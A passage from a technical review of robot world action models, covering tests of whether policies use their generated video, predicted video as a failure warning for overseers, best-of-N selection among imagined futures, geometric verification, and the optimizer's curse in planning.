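To corrupt the content, they mixed each slot with a fixed noise pattern at a strength of up to 0.5, keeping the slot's overall mean and variance. To reverse the time order, they swapped the two slots during the last quarter, the last half or all of the denoising. If the original future showed a robot lifting a cup, the reversed one would show the cup in the air and then nearer the table.

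| Strongest edit | Conditions | Change in predicted actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content corrupted | Familiar and unfamiliar | Under 1% | Not substantial |
| Time order reversed | Familiar | 2.3–2.4% | 6.1–11.1 points |
| Time order reversed | Unfamiliar | 12.8–14.4% | 24.2–32.4 points |

The generated future clearly affects the actions, since reversing it inside a fixed policy changes what the robot does. Even small changes in the actions can make a task fail. GreenWAM reports that when successful demonstrations were replayed with random joint errors of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), 80% still succeeded, but with errors of 0.1 radians, only 30% did.

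Tang and colleagues conclude that these policies rely mainly on the order of events in the generated future and largely tolerate damage to its exact content. Their evidence is strong that fine detail matters little, but weaker that the policies ignore what the future depicts. At a strength of 0.5, much of the original remains, perhaps enough to show where the arm and the cup end up. The policies also learned to act while their video was still partly noise, so added noise is not unusual input for them. A reversed future is much more unusual, which may explain part of its effect.

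The result means that the generated future affects the robot's movement, but many of its visible details may not. A sharp, realistic picture of a cup doesn't show that the robot used the cup's texture, edges or even exact position to choose its movement. The order of events, such as whether the hand approaches the cup or moves away from it, gives a viewer a better clue to that choice.

### Which parts of the future affect the action

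GlanceWAM also succeeded almost as often when it generated the image in one denoising step (71.2%) as in ten (71.5%), although the one-step image was visibly less sharp. Wang, An and colleagues infer that the policy uses the broad layout of the scene.

They found which parts of the predicted image most affect the robot's actions by replacing small patches of it with the matching patches of the present view, as if nothing would change there. The actions changed most when the patch covered the coming interaction, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. The action network often drew most heavily on these same places, though the correlation was only moderate (0.55 over 12 scenes).

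Other policies are less selective about which parts of the scene affect their actions. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) disturbed a world model's internal activations one location at a time and found that areas unrelated to the task also had a large effect on the action. Such a policy may fail when someone changes the background or adds an irrelevant object. A person watching its video would probably look at the gripper and not notice that a patch of wall was affecting its movements.

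The part of the predicted future that matters most also changes during a task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the prediction while a real robot carried out tasks such as opening drawers and handing over plates. The middle and distant parts mattered more while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, and the near part mattered more during grasping, placing and handovers. The next few frames are therefore a better guide to why the gripper closed than the end of the video.

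### Substituting a different future

Replacing the generated future with an equally believable one would be a stronger test than noise or reversal. No published study appears to have done this with a policy that generates video and actions together, then checked whether the robot follows the new future. The patches in GlanceWAM come closest because they contain realistic content, but they change only a small area and show the present rather than the future. Agima, the puzzle-solving agent that plans with generated images, did better when researchers gave it true images of each result, but that test corrected its futures rather than steering it towards a different one.

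Suppose a robot has to pick up either of two identical cups. In some runs its video shows it reaching for the left cup, and in others for the right. An experimenter could save a video of the robot reaching for the right cup and insert it into a run that would otherwise have gone left. Since the policy denoises video and actions together, the experimenter would have to add noise to the saved video at each step to match the noise level of the policy's own unfinished prediction. If the arm now goes right, the destination shown in the video influences the action. If it still goes left, the video has little effect on which cup the robot chooses. As a control, inserting a different video of the robot reaching for the left cup should leave the choice unchanged.

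### Reading GreenWAM's imagination

GreenWAM generates video and actions together. For every chunk of actions, its developers compared the decoded video with the camera's recordings. They tested the policy on 50 RoboTwin tasks, in standard scenes like those in its training data and in randomized scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

In one failure in a standard scene, the robot stacked blocks in the wrong order. The predicted frames matched the recorded ones throughout, including the mistake. The developers reviewed 20 random failures in standard scenes, and the policy had correctly predicted the result in 19. In other cases, it correctly predicted that the robot would never release a block or would drop an object beside its target.

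GreenWAM learned to predict video and actions that go together, but nothing in this process checks the predicted result against the instruction and rejects a bad one before the robot acts. A person who sees in the predicted video that the wrong block is about to go on top could stop the robot, but would have little warning because each prediction covers only one chunk of actions.

In randomized scenes, the policy misread the scene more often. In 13 of 20 failures, the predicted video departed from what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object, as the video had predicted. Success also depended much more on the accuracy of the predictions. The success rate fell from 85% in the episodes with the most accurate video to 27% in those with the least accurate. In standard scenes, it stayed between 86% and 96%, except in the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors.

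Randomized episodes with accurate video in the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor video in the same period, so poor predictions were not just a result of episodes that had already gone wrong. An overseer could therefore use early prediction errors as a warning that the robot is in a scene it doesn't understand. The bad video may not have caused the bad actions, because a strange background could disrupt both, and GreenWAM did not test this by editing the video.

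A mismatch between the video and the actions generated with it is a related warning sign. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the predicted actions would produce the predicted changes in the scene, and found that in many tasks they agreed better in successes than in failures. GreenWAM's failures in standard scenes would probably have passed this check because the robot did what the video showed, so an overseer has to compare the video with the task to catch them.

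## Robots that choose among several imagined futures

A WAM usually generates one future and carries out the actions that came with it, even when, as in some of GreenWAM's failures, that future shows a mistake. Developers can let the robot choose among several futures without retraining the policy, a method called best-of-N selection:

1. The WAM runs N times on the present observation o, with different noise each time, and generates N pairs of a future v and a chunk of actions a.
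2. A scoring rule s gives each future a number. Some rules also use the present image or the instruction.
3. The robot carries out the chunk whose future has the highest score: a = aⱼ, where j = argmax s(vᵢ).
4. It looks at the scene again and repeats the process.

Unlike tree search, this method does not branch at each imagined step. Even in a WAM that computes each action before its video, the futures determine which of the N chunks the robot carries out, but only through the score.

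### Three futures and three scores

Suppose a robot has to place a mug under the spout of a coffee machine. It imagines three futures, and engineers can choose among three scoring rules:

| Imagined future | Task progress | Sharpness | Similarity to the present image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the mug stands under the spout, slightly blurred | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B: the mug stands beside the machine, in crisp detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
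| C: the gripper misses and the mug stays where it was | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The robot carries out A if it scores the videos by progress, B if it scores them by sharpness and C if it scores them by similarity. Someone who watches all three videos but doesn't know the scoring rule can't tell which action the robot will take.

Now suppose the robot scores sharpness, and an experimenter sharpens video A until it scores 0.95. The robot switches to A, although the predicted events are the same. If the experimenter instead edits video B so that the mug falls to the floor, but keeps the video equally sharp, the robot still chooses B. The robot passes the intervention test even though what happens to the mug doesn't affect its choice.

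### How much the usual scores gain

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested more than a dozen scores for choosing among candidates, using Cosmos Policy, a WAM with 2 billion parameters, on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. With a single candidate, the robot succeeded in 65.9% of trials. With four candidates, choosing by the policy's own value estimate gave the highest success rate, 66.8%. Choosing by physical plausibility gave the lowest, 64.3%, and using a vision-language model to judge whether the future showed progress gave 64.7%. The uncertainty range for the value estimate's gain is −1.5 to +3.2 points, so the test neither establishes a benefit nor rules out a moderate one.

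Some of these scores were based on little information because Cosmos Policy predicts the scene at only one future moment. Rules built to judge video received several copies of that moment. When the vision-language model rated the candidates numerically, it often gave all four the same rating (in 60% or 79% of decisions, depending on the question), and the robot then took the first.

To measure how much a perfect score could help, the researchers saved 48 decisions from four tasks and generated 16 candidates for each. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the saved state, carried out the candidate's actions, and let the policy finish the task. In a second experiment, they used 64 decisions from all stages of a task and carried out each action chunk in full.

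| How the robot chooses among 16 candidates | Success, first experiment | Success, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to the present image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Progress, judged by a vision-language model | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Best candidate in hindsight | 79.2% | 59.4% |

Choosing by score closed almost none of the gap between random choice and choice with hindsight. In the first experiment, however, only 6 of the 48 decisions had both successful and failed candidates, so no rule could change the result of the other 42. The whole gap therefore comes from those six decisions, in which 17.7% of candidates succeeded on average, and it equals 6/48 × (1 − 0.177), or 10.3 percentage points. Choosing by the learned value or by the progress score led to a failed candidate all six times, while random choice would have led to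 a successful one about once. Six decisions are too few to show that the scores are worse than chance.

### How much of the gap is luck

Picking the best candidate after seeing the outcomes also overstates how much a score could help. Suppose four candidates are equally good and each independently leads to success half the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, so picking in hindsight beats picking at random by 44 percentage points, even though no score available beforehand could do better than random.

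Gao, Cao and colleagues measured this effect in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026). They repeated the first experiment on three RoboCasa tasks and found a similar gain from hindsight, 12.3 points. They then ran each candidate four more times, chose the best candidate using three of those runs and tested it on the fourth. In these runs the gain from hindsight was 10.2 points, but only 0.9 points of it, about 9%, remained in the test.

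Three runs are too few to identify a candidate that is only slightly better, so 9% is a low estimate. With 17 runs per candidate on LIBERO-Plus, the researchers estimated that a score could actually close between 24% and 52% of the original gap for Cosmos Policy. For two other WAMs, the upper limit was about two thirds. The scores that Yuan and colleagues tested therefore fell short by much less than the original gap suggests.

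One reason is that the candidates barely differ. After 16 steps, the gripper positions in different candidates were typically 0.15 to 0.35 cm apart. Gao and colleagues created more varied candidates by shifting the policy's own movement by about 2 to 10 cm in each of six directions. With these candidates, at least two thirds of the gain from hindsight remained on a fresh run, and the best candidate beat the policy's own choice by 4.5 to 16 points. But with the largest shifts, the average candidate was 7 to 14 points worse than the policy's choice, so a robot needs a good way to score the candidates before choosing one.

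### Information in the future that the score leaves out

The learned value that Yuan and colleagues tested comes from Cosmos Policy's value head. After extra training on the policy's own attempts, the value head ranked a situation that led to success above one that led to failure about 90% of the time.

It was nearly useless for choosing between actions in the same situation. Gao and colleagues compared the ranking of the candidates with how often each really succeeded, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one:

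| What ranked the candidates | Average correlation with real success |
|---|---|
| Value head | 0.01 |
| Linear probe of the imagined future | 0.19 |
| Linear probe of the real future | 0.15 |

The researchers trained the probes on candidates they had carried out in other situations. The correlation of 0.19 is weak, but it was no higher with the real future, so the prediction does not seem to limit the ranking. The researchers suggest that the value head learned mainly from differences between situations, which are much larger than differences between two actions in one situation.

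The probe might have relied on the proposed action instead of its predicted consequence, since the network processes both together. To test this, the researchers also trained a probe on the part of the network that holds the action. The predicted future still helped to rank the candidates after the researchers removed everything the action probe could explain (a correlation of 0.11). The action added almost nothing once they had accounted for the predicted future (0.02).

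These probes read the network's internal activations, so a person looking at the decoded images might not find the same information. The result is also an unusual failure, in which the activations contain a useful forecast but the number the robot uses to compare its imagined futures and choose among them hardly reflects that forecast.

Gao and colleagues then built a better selector. A gate first estimates whether the policy's own chunk will fail. If failure looks likely, the robot imagines twelve shifted versions of the chunk, and a trained ranker picks one. Otherwise, the robot carries out the original. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on the tasks used to train the selector, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks it had never seen.

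The evidence is mixed on whether this gain comes from the imagined futures. On the training tasks, a ranker that received only the present situation and the direction of each shift gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full selector. Most of the benefit there may therefore come from learning which way to move in each situation. The imagined futures still determine the full selector's choices, even though a selector without them would often do about as well.

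### Choosing the future with consistent geometry

A score can help without using any information about the task. *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduced GeoBoN, which checks whether the futures predicted for a camera covering the whole workspace and a camera on the robot's wrist could show the same three-dimensional scene.

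In most of the tests, a separate network estimated the depth of each point in both predicted images. GeoBoN projects the wrist camera's points into the main camera's view and compares the two depths at each pixel:

error = average of |ln(projected depth / estimated depth)|

If the main view places a cup 1.0 metre away and the wrist view implies 1.2 metres, that pixel contributes ln 1.2, or about 0.18, to the error. The robot carries out the candidate with the smallest average error.

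With eight candidates, GeoBoN raised success on RoboCasa from 66.3% to 68.4% for Cosmos Policy and from 80.8% to 82.5% for another WAM. The uncertainty ranges for both gains exclude zero. Using Cosmos Policy's value head to choose among eight candidates gave a success rate of only 66.1%. GeoBoN also raised success by 1.1 to 2.1 points on LIBERO's long tasks and on RoboTwin.

The candidates differ little, but a robot chooses many times in one task, so small advantages could add up to these gains. The gains are averages, and not every type of task improved. For the second WAM, success rose from 73.3% to 83.7% on coffee-making tasks but fell from 96.7% to 92.1% on doors and drawers, where the policy was already nearly perfect.

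GeoBoN chooses the imagined future with the most consistent geometry, without using the instruction. It can therefore choose a future in which the robot neatly places the wrong cup over one in which the robot picks up the right cup but a finger looks distorted. An overseer should not assume that the winning video shows the future the robot rated most likely to complete the task.

### When the future barely depends on the action

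Comparing imagined futures helps a robot choose only if each future shows what the action would do. Many world models have been trained mostly on expert demonstrations, in which the robot rarely makes mistakes. These models can learn to predict that a cup will be lifted whenever the gripper is near it, whatever the gripper does.

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on such demonstrations. They gave each model both expert actions and other feasible ones, such as slightly altered movements and the actions of imperfect policies. They then carried out the same actions in a simulator and compared the gripper's path in the generated video with the true path. For all six models, the average path error was 1 to 3.5 cm larger on the other actions than on the expert ones. Some videos were visibly distorted, while others showed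 smooth, believable motion that did not match the command. The believable errors are more dangerous because a viewer has no reason to doubt the video. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors of all six models.

A model can also follow the arm correctly and still get the object wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, gave five models actions that included misplaced and badly timed grasps, which push, tilt or drop the object. They compared the predictions with a baseline that simply repeats the first frame:

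| Model | Error in gripper motion | Error in object motion |
|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.47 | 9.38 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 5.87 | 9.07 |
| Cosmos3 Nano, after training on simulated successes and failures | 2.12 | 6.51 |

Before the extra training, Cosmos3 Nano predicted the gripper far better than the baseline, but the object hardly any better. None of the five models beat the baseline on object motion by more than 10.4%, and two did worse than the baseline. In such a video, the arm visibly follows the command while the object stays close to where it started, but the task's success usually depends on the object.

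Suppose a robot considers three grasps, one of which would knock over a cup. Its model fails to distinguish between them and generates a video of a lifted cup for each, and the videos score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79. The robot takes the second grasp because of a meaningless difference of 0.01. Editing any of the three videos could change its choice, so the rollouts drive the action, but they contain no information about which grasp is safe.

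Some WAMs have this fault less than others. Gao and colleagues could partly recover the direction of a 2 cm shift from Cosmos Policy's imagined futures, about as well as they could from real ones.

A model that responds to actions can still rank them wrongly. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded steps from four simulated tasks and treated the real result of each step as the goal. They then looked for an action, close to the recorded one, whose predicted result was nearer the goal than the recorded action's predicted result. They often found one, but when they ran these actions in the simulator, the results on average missed the goal, so a planner using this model would have preferred the wrong action.

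Any imperfect model will have some such cases very close to the recorded action, but in several tasks they were also common farther from it. Penalizing these errors during training raised planning success, for example from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of a task that involves moving between two rooms.

### Why the winning future is too optimistic

Selection creates a further bias, even when a model's errors are as often too low as too high. Suppose N actions would each really earn 5, and the model's prediction for each is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. The highest prediction is 4 only if all N are too low, which has a probability of 1/2^N. Otherwise it is 6. The average prediction for the chosen action is therefore

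6 − 2/2^N

| Number of candidates | Average prediction for the chosen action | Average real return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 5 |
| 8 | 5.99 | 5 |

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It can also lead to worse choices when the model is less accurate about some actions than others. Suppose a familiar action earns 5 and the model predicts it exactly, while three unfamiliar actions earn 4 each, with predictions that are independently and equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. With probability 7/8, at least one unfamiliar action has a predicted return of 6, and the robot chooses it. The robot's average return is therefore 5 − 7/8 = 4.125, compared with 5 if it always took the familiar action. Best-of-N selection lacks the protection that MuZero gets from choosing by visit count.

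GeoBoN shows the effect in practice. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the winner had an unusually good score even though another candidate's image was almost identical. This happened in 7% of choices with two candidates, 12% with eight and 32% with sixteen. Success on RoboCasa stopped rising at eight candidates. The value head of Cosmos Policy has a similar problem. When Gao and colleagues scored the same six candidates twice with fresh noise, the two rounds agreed on the best one only 15% to 27% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

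A planner can make the bias worse by adjusting its actions to improve the prediction. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. It starts from random actions and changes them step by step to reduce the predicted distance from a goal. If C is the real cost of a plan and ε is the model's optimism about it, the predicted cost is

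C_pred = C − ε

A change to the plan can lower the predicted cost by lowering C, which helps the robot, or by raising ε, which only makes the forecast more wrong. The researchers stopped the search at different points in 720 situations and carried out the plans:

| Search steps | Real error after carrying out the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted error fell throughout, but the real error stopped falling after the first steps. The gap between them nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

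The same model could still compare plans that had not gone through this search. It picked the best of eight plans 22% of the time when they came from a network trained to propose routes to a goal, and 12% of the time when they had been heavily optimized, compared with 12.5% by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore generate plans with the proposal network, adjust them for only five steps, and use the world model to choose among them. Success in the maze rose from 67.6% to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the planning computation.

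A single post-hoc rollout avoids this bias because it wasn't selected for its high prediction. In the example with equal actions, its prediction averages 5, which is the real return. However, a policy that learned inside the same model, like Dreamer's actor, may already favour actions that the model overrates. The post-hoc rollout can also be wrong for other reasons, such as when the model responds too weakly to the action, and it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

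When a robot chooses among imagined futures, an overseer can run the winning actions through the model again with fresh noise and look at the new prediction instead of the one that won. This removes errors that vary from run to run, but not a mistake the model makes every time it receives those actions. Such a mistake would show up only in a comparison with the real result or with a model that does not share it.
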